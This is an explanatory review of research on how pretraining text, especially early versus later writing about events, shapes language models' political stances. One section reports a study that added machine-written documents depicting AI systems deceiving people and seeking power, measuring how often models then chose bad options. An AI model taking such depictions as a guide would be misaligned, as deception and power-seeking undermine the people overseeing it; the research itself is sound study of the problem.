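Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so discussion from a single evening is spread throughout training. Its effect on the model depends on the total number of documents about the event and how far apart they appear in training. Thirty documents about a quarrel may have almost no effect. When thousands of people make the same complaint about a major event in their own words, the situation resembles the experiment with paraphrases.

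Whether a model learns a fact depends on more than repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a roughly linear relationship between how often a fact appears and how likely a model is to recall it. But *LMEnt* (2025), which compares models at intervals of 20,000 training steps, found that they forgot some facts that had just appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared at most ten times. The share of facts learned was highest in the last interval, which fits the idea that gains fade.

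*Fresh in memory* found that models can directly use information about training order, so a model could in principle give more weight to an account because it came later in training. The experiment did not test whether models use this information to choose between conflicting claims.

### When accounts contradict each other

To see whether training favors the truth when both sides are equally common, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

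share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

The sum in the denominator covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

Earlier experiments usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which overstates the model's preference for the truth. Suppose half of the documents about a disaster give the right death toll and the rest are divided equally among ten wrong figures. A model that copies these frequencies will assign the right figure ten times the probability of any wrong one, even though it has no preference for the truth. In Krestnikov's largest basic model, the correct solution beat a single wrong one 87.4% of the time, but its share of the total probability was only 59.0%.

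That 59.0% was for random errors, which differed from problem to problem. When the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the correct solution. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference in either case. In larger models, with up to three billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a learnable pattern. The correct solution did have some advantage over a different false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

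These models are very small, and arithmetic is very different from news, but the result suggests that scattered mistakes in early reports do less harm than a shared one. In the week of the Grenfell Tower fire, newspapers printed death tolls that changed from day to day, so no single wrong figure was repeated very often. If all the early reports had blamed the fire on the same wrong cause, next-word prediction alone might have done little to keep a model from learning it, and any correction would have had to come from later documents.

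The same arithmetic could distort opinions. Suppose 40% of the comments on a new law make one objection, while the other 60% support the law, split evenly among six reasons. The objection is the most common argument, so a model asked for the main point in the debate might well give it, even though most commenters favor the law.

### Does a newspaper outweigh a post?

Writing style can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory biographies of each in different styles, such as newspaper and social media. They trained existing models on equal numbers of biographies in each style, then tested which version of each fact the models assigned a higher probability.

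The newspaper version won 60.7% of the time in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta, and 77.3% of the time in Pythia-6.9B. In two Chinese models, it won 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. Correct spelling won over poor spelling by a similar margin in most of the models, and in the Pythia family the advantage of newspaper style grew with model size. The results varied widely by type of fact. In LLaMA-2-7B, the newspaper version won 77.6% of the time for birth dates but only 52.5% for employers, close to chance. GPT-4 helped write the biographies, so the "social media" text was an imitation of a post.

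Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features go with statements that the rest of the training text supports. To test this, they put the names of made-up newspapers at the start of some biographies and controlled how often other documents agreed with each group of newspapers. The model favored the better-supported group, even on people for whom there was no supporting text, but had almost no preference when the groups had equal support.

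Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found the same thing when the labels were two random strings of letters. In the first round of training, statements marked with one string always agreed with the other documents, and statements marked with the second string never did. In the second round, the model was trained on new statements that no other document confirmed or contradicted, each marked with one of the two strings. It later relied more on those marked with the string that had been reliable.

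The effect was small, but it held over 20 repetitions and was stronger in larger models. It was also somewhat fragile, since it appeared only when the words in each statement came in certain orders, and on one direct test the model did better with a third string it had never seen than with the reliable one.

Both experiments used further training on small, artificial collections, so the size of these effects in real pretraining is unknown. They still give a reason to doubt the simplest form of the worry. An emerging event has no later record to show which early account was right, but a model can apply what it learned from older subjects, where newspapers probably agreed with the rest of the record more often than posts did. One article may therefore influence the model more than one post. Neither experiment tested opinions or showed how many posts it would take to outweigh one article.

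### Training on one political side

The best-known experiment on opinions is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They built six collections of about equal size, three from Reddit and three from news outlets, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The "centrist" Reddit text came from communities that were not about politics. They then further trained two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

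Feng and colleagues measured the result with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Lower scores are more liberal or left-wing. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

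RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 points after training on news. Its economic score moved less after Reddit text (0.61) than after news (0.90). Feng and colleagues think this is because people on social media argue more about social issues, while newspapers cover the economy more. The averages are hard to interpret, though. A single six-point shift would make the average size of three shifts at least 2.0, so if the 1.60 average covers the three Reddit collections, shifts in opposite directions must partly cancel out, and the average understates how far Reddit text moved the model.

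The researchers also divided each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the text from before and after. In most cases, the model trained on the later text was further from the political center. They attribute this to growing polarization in the United States. But the two periods also differ in their events, their subjects and the people posting, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. It also compares two political periods, rather than early and later text about the same event.

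The models in each pair started out identical and differed only in the added text, so the experiment shows that the text caused the differences in their scores. It is much less certain that the scores represent a stance. Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticisms that the test's scoring method is unclear, its statements are vague, it has a libertarian bias, and it concentrates on Western debates. Two numbers also cannot show that someone is liberal on one social issue and conservative on another.

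The test is even harder to apply to a model that does not answer questions. Feng and colleagues gave RoBERTa a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a free response, which other software classified. In response to the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, GPT-2 wrote about the diversity of women entrepreneurs and whom they might hire, which barely addressed the statement. The researchers did vary the wording, however, and report that using several prompts made the responses more stable and consistent.

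Tasks that did not rely on a questionnaire also gave some support, though the differences were small. Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using identical examples for each. The model previously trained on left-leaning news text scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning model scored 86.2% and the right-leaning one 86.9%.

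### The politics of open training data

Nobody chose the text in a real corpus to be partisan, so its slant is probably weaker than in those six collections. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured the slant of the training data for three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They sampled documents from each training set, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

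The last column of the results table gives the correlation between the positions in the documents and the model's positions at that stage of training.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
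| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

More than 90% of the documents in every set were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, and the imbalance was greatest in the example answers that Olmo's developers used in post-training. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labeling method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

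Ceron and colleagues then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, environmental protection and social welfare. For the documents, they calculated a stance on each issue as:

document stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

Here *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. If 600 documents support stricter limits on migration and 200 oppose them, the stance is 400/800, or 0.5.

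For the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a policy is then:

model stance = (*a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*r*ₙ) / *n*

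The model answered *n* statements about the policy, and *r* is its response to each one, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. For each statement, *a* is 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. A model that agrees half the time and disagrees half the time scores zero. The score includes changes of wording, so a model can't score high unless its answers stay consistent across them.

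The average correlation between documents and models was 0.88. For Olmo's base model, the correlation was above 0.9 before any post-training, so the example answers used in post-training cannot be the only source of the pattern. For Pythia, the correlation was not statistically significant, probably because many of its answers were invalid.

A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence, however. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues are also not independent, because people who hold left-wing views on one tend to hold them on the others. If the documents and the model both lean left in general, both will show high support for welfare and environmental protection and low support for migration limits, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

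The four sets of pretraining and midtraining text also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's stances must correlate at 0.71 or more with the second corpus, even if the model never trained on it. The correlations therefore cannot show that a model's stances come from its own training data in particular. A language model also judged the stance of the documents, so any slant it shares with the three models would raise the correlation further.

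Ceron and colleagues call their findings "associative rather than causal" because they did not change any training data. They also did not record who wrote the documents or when, so an imbalance of this kind could come from early posts, decades of journalism, or both.

### Same events, different writers

An experiment in *Nature* comes closer to isolating the effect of who is speaking. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news articles scripted by the Chinese government. The second contained state-controlled media articles that the government had not scripted, chosen to match the first set in topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages. Every model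 then received the same kind of post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or random web pages also made the answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the country a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

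The two sets of news covered the same subjects at the same times, so the difference in their effects must come from how the articles were written. This is the strongest evidence that the source of a text can change a model's stance. The effect also persisted after post-training, although that training was in a different language from the test and did not aim to remove political opinions. However, a government script is far more uniform than what a crowd of early posters writes, and a model trained on little Chinese text may be unusually easy to influence in that language.

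Waight and colleagues also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus based on Common Crawl, shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. The share was much higher, up to 24%, among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the corpus through copies on other sites.

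### Changing how people write about AI

The other large experiment changed a model's pretraining from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn to behave like the AI systems they read about. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- a baseline with ordinary web text
- a model whose text had most of the discussion of AI removed
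- a model with added documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions
- a model with added documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well

Other language models wrote the added documents in forms such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. To test the models, the researchers described situations in which an AI assistant could act well or badly and asked them to choose between two options. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations, drawn from articles and similar sources, with about 2,800 documents for each. Another 1,503 situations, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

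| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a very large effect, even in situations they did not describe. The documents about bad behavior raised the rate by only six points, and only where they matched the test. Ordinary web text already contains plenty of stories about dangerous AI, which may be why a few million more added little.

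Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of the documents about bad behavior disappeared after post-training, and the model trained on them did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that more exposure to bad behavior may make a model easier to train out of it.

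Base models changed most when the researchers added the documents near the end of training, which fits the finding by Chang and colleagues that gains fade as training continues. After post-training, the model that had documents about good behavior throughout its training chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model that had them only in a final stage, about 1% of its training, used roughly a tenth as much added text and chose badly 15.2% of the time.

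For an emerging event, the training stage at which a developer adds the newest documents could matter more than how many there are. Recent posts shuffled into pretraining would have less influence than the same posts in midtraining. The midtraining mix for Olmo 3 contained little that resembled early discussion of the news, but other developers may use a different mix.

The experiment shows that changing the pretraining text can change a model's choices, and that some of the change can survive post-training. Adding 1% of favorable documents lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 points, while a filter that flagged over 9% of the pretraining text lowered it by 14 points. These results don't support a simple rule that stance follows the balance of the text. How directly a document addresses the question seems to matter more than its share of the corpus.

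The exact numbers warrant caution. The researchers had the budget to train each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. The questions had two options and the models were small. The subject is also unusual, because the documents describe how AIs act and the test identifies the model as an AI, whereas news about a new tax would not be about the model.

### Early and late text about the same event

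A study of news audiences is the closest anyone has come to comparing a model of an event's first weeks with a model of its later months. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, a 2018 model trained on Wikipedia and books. They trained separate copies of it, each on one week of one outlet's COVID-19 coverage, an average of 384 articles. They then turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the probabilities of the possible answers with the answers each outlet's audience gave pollsters between March and June 2020.

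The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. It remained useful after the researchers accounted for the audiences' age, education, race and sex. In a second test, on confidence in the economy, the correlation was only 0.10. Chu and colleagues think one reason may be that people had weaker prior opinions about a new virus than about the economy. They stress that the study does not show that the news caused people's opinions.

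It does show that a week of articles can change a model's answers, since the copies differed only in those articles. The researchers also trained a model on each week of *The New York Times* in 2020. They used the late January model to predict that about 45% of the paper's readers would call the virus a minor threat to Americans' health. The predicted share fell to about 25% over the next few months, in line with surveys.

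So a model trained only on the first weeks of coverage would have given a noticeably different answer from one trained only on spring coverage. But the articles all came from the same newspaper, so the change is not evidence that early writers are a different group of people. The facts had also changed between January, when there were few known cases in the United States, and April, by which time the virus had killed tens of thousands of Americans. No developer trains a model on a single week of articles, so the result also does not show what happens when a corpus contains both early and later articles.

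A direct test would need to separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of when it was written. Researchers could take an old event with a long record, such as the Grenfell fire, and collect equal amounts of text from three sources: social media posts from the first month, newspaper articles from the same month, and articles from the same newspapers several years later. They would train a copy of one base model on each set, then ask each copy questions that later findings do not settle, such as how much the government should spend on replacing cladding. Comparing the answers from the models trained on posts and early articles would show the effect of who was writing and how, while comparing those from the models trained on early and later articles would show the effect of time, including what people had learned since.

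Such a test looks feasible, since 6,400 documents were enough to shift Llama 2's stance. Training on all three sets in different proportions would then show whether a model's stance follows the majority of the text, the most recent text or the most formal text.

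## Do models take different positions on new issues than on old ones?

There is very little direct evidence. No published study seems to have compared models' stances on emerging events and long-running debates with all else equal. Researchers have tested models on hundreds of political issues, but they chose the issues for other reasons and did not sort them by age. The closest evidence comes from one simulated opinion poll and from comparisons that happen to be possible within larger studies.

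### Polling a model about a war it had not read about

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, could predict how Americans would answer a survey. For each of seven questions, the model wrote 8,000 short letters to the editor, 100 for every combination of ideology, age group, gender and race, and scored each imaginary writer's position. The researchers compared these scores with the answers of about 60,000 Americans surveyed in the fall of 2022.

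The model did well on most questions when the researchers compared ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative. The correlation between its scores and the survey was 98% on banning all abortions and 97% on approval of the Supreme Court. It did badly on whether the United States should stay out of the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. People of every ideology broadly supported involvement in the survey, but the model predicted much lower support and wide disagreement, with very liberal Americans firmly against involvement. It generated letters arguing that the country should not police the world, a position Sanders and colleagues trace to the left's opposition to earlier wars such as the Iraq War.

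This error came from missing data rather than skewed data. The training data covered Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the troop buildup of 2021 but not the invasion, so the model drew on an older dispute. A model trained on text up to March 2022 would have had plenty of text about the invasion, but all of it from the first weeks. If its answers were wrong, they would probably resemble the views of whoever had written most in those weeks.

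An event after the cutoff does not always cause such an error. The *Dobbs* ruling on abortion also came after GPT-3.5's data ended, yet the model predicted responses to the abortion and Supreme Court questions better than any others. Both sides had set out their positions on abortion decades earlier and did not switch after the ruling, whereas the old alignment no longer applied to the war.

The survey may also make Americans look more united on Ukraine than they were. Respondents selected statements from a list, and Sanders and colleagues counted each unselected statement as strong disagreement. Someone with no opinion on the war would therefore count as a strong supporter of involvement.

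*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tried a similar exercise on survey questions from 2026. It gave simulated respondents information from a 2025 survey and had them answer 22 questions that were not in that survey. Nine of the questions had not appeared in any form in earlier waves. Those nine were no easier to predict than the rest, and for nearly all 22 the simulated answers were distributed differently from the real ones. Real answers to repeated questions were stable from year to year, so changing opinions do not explain the errors. The study does not test new events, though, because a new survey question can be about an old subject.

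### What the issue lists allow

The largest stance benchmark is *IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025). They took 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, and combined them into prompts such as "write a blog about AI regulation". Each issue had neutral, positive and negative versions. The researchers ran a reduced set of 636,000 prompts through eight models. Another model then classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable, with a separate label for refusals.

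With neutral prompts, every model gave the same kind of response more than half the time on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, usually staying neutral on 69 of them and usually taking a side on the other 111. On 20 issues that the researchers could match with an online poll, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

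The list includes historical subjects, such as the Yugoslav Wars, and newer ones, such as regulating cryptocurrency. Röttger and colleagues did not compare them by age, but someone could do so by dating the issues. An issue needed at least 15 similar prompts in the collected conversations to make the list, so very new events, or a controversy that lasted only a week, would rarely qualify.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them territorial disputes or conflicts between states. They put each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. They did not compare the issues by age, but their results allow a rough comparison. The table covers seven of the disputes, and its last column counts the models that gave the opposite answer to at least one wording.

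| Dispute | Began | Most common answer | Models giving it | Models that switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuril Islands | 1945 | Japan is justified | 7 of 9 | 4 |
| Kashmir | 1947 | India is justified | 8 of 9 | 8 |
| Chinese rule in Tibet | 1950 | Not justified | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| Aegean islands | 1970s | Greece is justified | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Crimea | 2014 | Belongs to Ukraine | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| Blockade of Qatar | 2017 | Not justified | 9 of 9 | 2 |
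| Russia's war in Ukraine | 2022 | Ukraine is justified | 9 of 9 | 2 |

The models were steadier on the three newer disputes than on most of the older ones. One would expect the opposite if long debates gave models settled positions and new events made their answers erratic. But seven disputes is a very small sample, and the newer ones differ in other ways. An invasion or a blockade is a recent act that most governments have judged, while the Kashmir dispute has had two established sides since 1947. The war in Ukraine was also no longer an emerging event when the newest of these models came out, since it had lasted more than three years and produced an enormous amount of text.

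The newest study of this kind, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), covers the Swedish election of September 2026. It tested six current models on 77 of the *IssueBench* writing tasks, translated into Swedish, on 107 policy proposals. Most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's texts were entirely supportive on 50, and Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant.

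This list also mixes old and new proposals. Swedes have argued about nuclear power and a wealth tax for decades, while leaving NATO only became possible after Sweden joined in March 2024. But the prompts would complicate a comparison by age, because the "neutral" version of a task could be to write an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive text. No model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the country's gender recognition law, two proposals that point in opposite political directions. The scores therefore partly measure how readily the models argue for whatever the prompt proposes.

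### Votes and decisions on either side of a cutoff

A study of Swiss referendums comes closer to a before-and-after test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the official summaries of 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to answer yes or no. He compared votes held before and after each model's release to check whether the models were reproducing results from their training data. Cohere's Command A matched the national result on 80% of earlier votes and 75% of later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched it on 75% and 62.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so one different answer would change the later figure by 12.5 points.

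How often a model agrees with the majority also doesn't show where it stands politically. It could agree equally often in both periods and still have moved from left to right. The later votes test models on events they hadn't seen, as Sanders and colleagues did, but here the Swiss government's summary supplied the missing facts. They don't test what happens when a model has read a few weeks of posts.

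Barmettler's main result is that the models agreed most with left-wing parties on a questionnaire of general policy questions, but on the referendums most of them agreed most with parties in the center or center-right. Grok and Mistral mostly rejected change, whether progressive or conservative. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Benchmarks often present old issues as broad principles and new ones as specific bills, so a difference in the models' positions could come entirely from the type of question. The task matters as well, since a later version of Grok wrote supportive texts on many of the Swedish proposals.

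*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports a month-long experiment from the fall of 2026 in which chatbots did the same task for events from different dates. Twice a day, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations for their effect on the country over 50 years. Scores ranged from −5 to +5, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The table shows the average score across the chatbots.

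| Administration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Obama | +2.65 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Biden | +2.04 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

The chatbots' average confidence ranged from 3.0 to 4.1 on Obama's actions and from 2.4 to 3.5 on those of Trump's second term, the most recent. The chatbots may be less confident about new events because there is less evidence about them, but all the newest actions came from one president, so the lower scores could also reflect who took them. Scores do not consistently fall as actions get newer, since Biden's actions scored much higher than the older ones from Trump's first term.

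The experiment also produced an accidental test of newer training data. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its answers changed on the same days. It wrote longer comments and rated a set of hypothetical reforms as less beneficial. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed in size or confidence. If Anthropic was serving a version with seven more months of data on those days, the extra text about recent actions made little difference to its scores for them. That is a large assumption, because the cutoffs models give are often wrong. The chatbots could also search the web, so they might have had the newer information on every day of the test.

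### Ukraine, Gaza and elections across model versions

Successive versions of a model could help answer this question, because an event that is new for one version is old for the next. Most existing work instead tracks general political leanings. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the questionnaire and found that six had moved left and six right. *POW* (2025) measured how much of the political map a model will cover when asked to take on different roles. The range grew from Llama 2 to Llama 4, which covered up to half the map, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 67%. Vasilyev reports that Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often at new releases, along with more hedging. A new release usually changes the training data, the post-training and the system prompt at once, so none of these trends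 can be attributed to newer text about events.

The most detailed record of how models respond during an unfolding event comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day from July to November. They separated questions whose answers should change with the news from those whose answers should stay the same. Changes in the second group's answers probably came from changes to the model or the software around it. They found gradual drift and sudden shifts, and could match only some of the shifts to announced updates.

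During those months Joe Biden withdrew and Vice President Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee. All 12 models had come out before July, so anything they had learned about Harris in training dated from before her nomination. The models often linked her with "compassionate" and "honorable", and Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt". The researchers compared these associations before and after her nomination but do not attribute the difference to it. Only some of the models had live search, so someone could use the public dataset to check whether early coverage of her campaign changed only those models' answers.

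On Ukraine, *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) reports audits of three chatbots in October 2023 and May 2024, using prompts about common Russian disinformation. The audits measured accuracy and how often the Kremlin's view appeared. The software behind all three chatbots changes constantly. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared languages instead of dates, putting 20 statements about the war to current versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini in 112 languages, ten times each. The balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers varied by language, in much the same pattern for all three models. Alali and colleagues also found that models tended to support the side whose language the question was in.

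This pattern could arise if models learned about the same war from different groups of writers. It could also come from translation, or from post-training that works better in some languages than in others. By 2026 every major language had more than four years of text about the war, so a shortage of later writing does not explain the pattern.

On Gaza, all nine models in the 24-issue study answered that the Palestinian side was justified, but that conflict is both old and new. Nobody seems to have compared a model whose data stopped in late October 2023, a few weeks after the Hamas attack, with a later version whose data also covered the war that followed.

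### Why a skew in the base model may stay hidden

Even if early discussion gave a base model a slanted view of an event, users might never see it, because developers train assistants to be balanced on political topics. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 political topics. Its measure of bias was about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure counts all responses, the great majority of which have nothing to do with politics.

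A month later, Anthropic published results for pairs of requests from opposite political sides, covering 150 topics. A Claude model graded the responses and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's newer test of Sonnet 5.5, with and without a system prompt, shows that instructions alone can make a model more even-handed. Neither company has published results by the age of the topic.

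Outside researchers can see part of the effect of post-training by comparing base models with the assistants made from them. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts on X by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed the position in each. Post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

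Refusals can also hide a stance. *MillStone* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position more than 30% of the time on 19 of 107 controversial issues. But a model that refuses one question can still show what it has learned when it answers others. Many of the models in the 2024 election study would not predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred a prediction from their other answers. They asked each model how all voters would respond to an exit poll question, and then how each candidate's voters would. If the answer for all voters was closer to the answer for Harris's voters, the model was implicitly predicting that she had more voters. The implied winner changed with the exit poll question, so these refusals were not hiding a stable opinion.

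Ceron and colleagues compared Olmo 3 at different stages of training and found that its stances on policy issues changed in strength but not in direction. The base model's stances were weak, and on two of the eight issues they were not statistically significant. Post-training could turn a weak lean into a clear one, or it could train the assistant not to express it.

Models may get less training in balance on new issues than on old ones. Developers can write balanced examples about abortion or gun control because everyone knows these topics are contested, but they can't write examples about a controversy that hasn't started. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favorable to gender-inclusive language, which Americans also disagree about. If balance on familiar topics does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, a slant from early text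 would be easiest to see on the events for which that text is most one-sided. But a general habit of presenting both sides could apply to any topic that looks political. The published tests do not settle this, because they use fixed lists of established topics.

A model's neutrality can also change without any announcement. In the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Vasilyev noticed that Opus 5 was much more neutral about presidential actions on five days. The share of scores of exactly zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The model still gave the same cutoff, and Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed. A researcher who tested an old issue on one of those days and a new issue a week later would have found a difference unrelated to either issue.

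### Live search and data voids

When an assistant uses live search, it relies largely on current pages rather than the model's memory of an event, so a skew in the training data matters less. In the first hours after an event, however, those pages are themselves early discussion.

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a search query that has few or no reliable results. Breaking news creates such voids because people start searching for a new name or phrase before anyone has checked the facts. If a user asks about an explosion ten minutes after it happened, and the search finds only three posts and a rumor on a small website, the answer will draw on those. It may still read as smoothly as a summary of thirty careful articles. An hour later, the same question may get a much better answer. For a minor event that reporters never cover, the void may be permanent.

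The best-known measurements of how often chatbots repeat false claims come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In August 2025, it tested ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Claude repeated them in 10% of responses, and Inflection, the worst performer, in about 57%. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard linked to the spread of live search.

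Those figures overstate the risk to an ordinary user. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. It also chose claims it knew to be false, so the figures are not error rates for news questions in general. The models are now more than a year old, and each answered only 30 prompts. Answers can also vary between attempts. Vasilyev cites an audit of three chatbots on disinformation about Ukraine in which up to 53% of prompts got answers of differing accuracy when the researchers repeated them in a new chat.

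Live search can also bring social media back into the answer. Pew Research Center studied the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that Google's AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most. Together the three sites made up 15% of the summaries' sources, slightly less than their 17% share of links in ordinary search results. The searches covered every subject, so the share for breaking news could be much higher or lower. It may also fall if Reddit limits most access to logged-in users.

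How much a few pages can change an answer depends on the model. Alali and colleagues changed the wording and language of their questions and added arguments for one or both sides. At least one of these changes altered the model's stance in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five of the 24 issues and Mistral on 19. A page from a search engine is much like an argument in the prompt, so two assistants could read the same early posts and give different answers.

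### The missing experiment

Researchers would have to control a model's training data to find out whether early text skews its stance on new events. The Grenfell Tower comparison separates the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of when it was written, but only for one event. A general answer requires many new events, and old issues to compare them with.

The experiment would start from a base model whose training data ends before all of the events. The researchers would continue training copies of it on different text about each event:

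1. text from the first month only
2. text from a year or more later only
3. half of each
4. half first-month text and half unrelated text

All four copies would get the same number of tokens and, as far as possible, the same proportions of posts, news articles and longer analysis. Otherwise a difference between the first two could come from the amount of text or the type of source. The fourth copy is there because the third has both later text and only half as much early text as the first. If the third and fourth copies had the same stance, the later text would have done nothing to counteract the early text.

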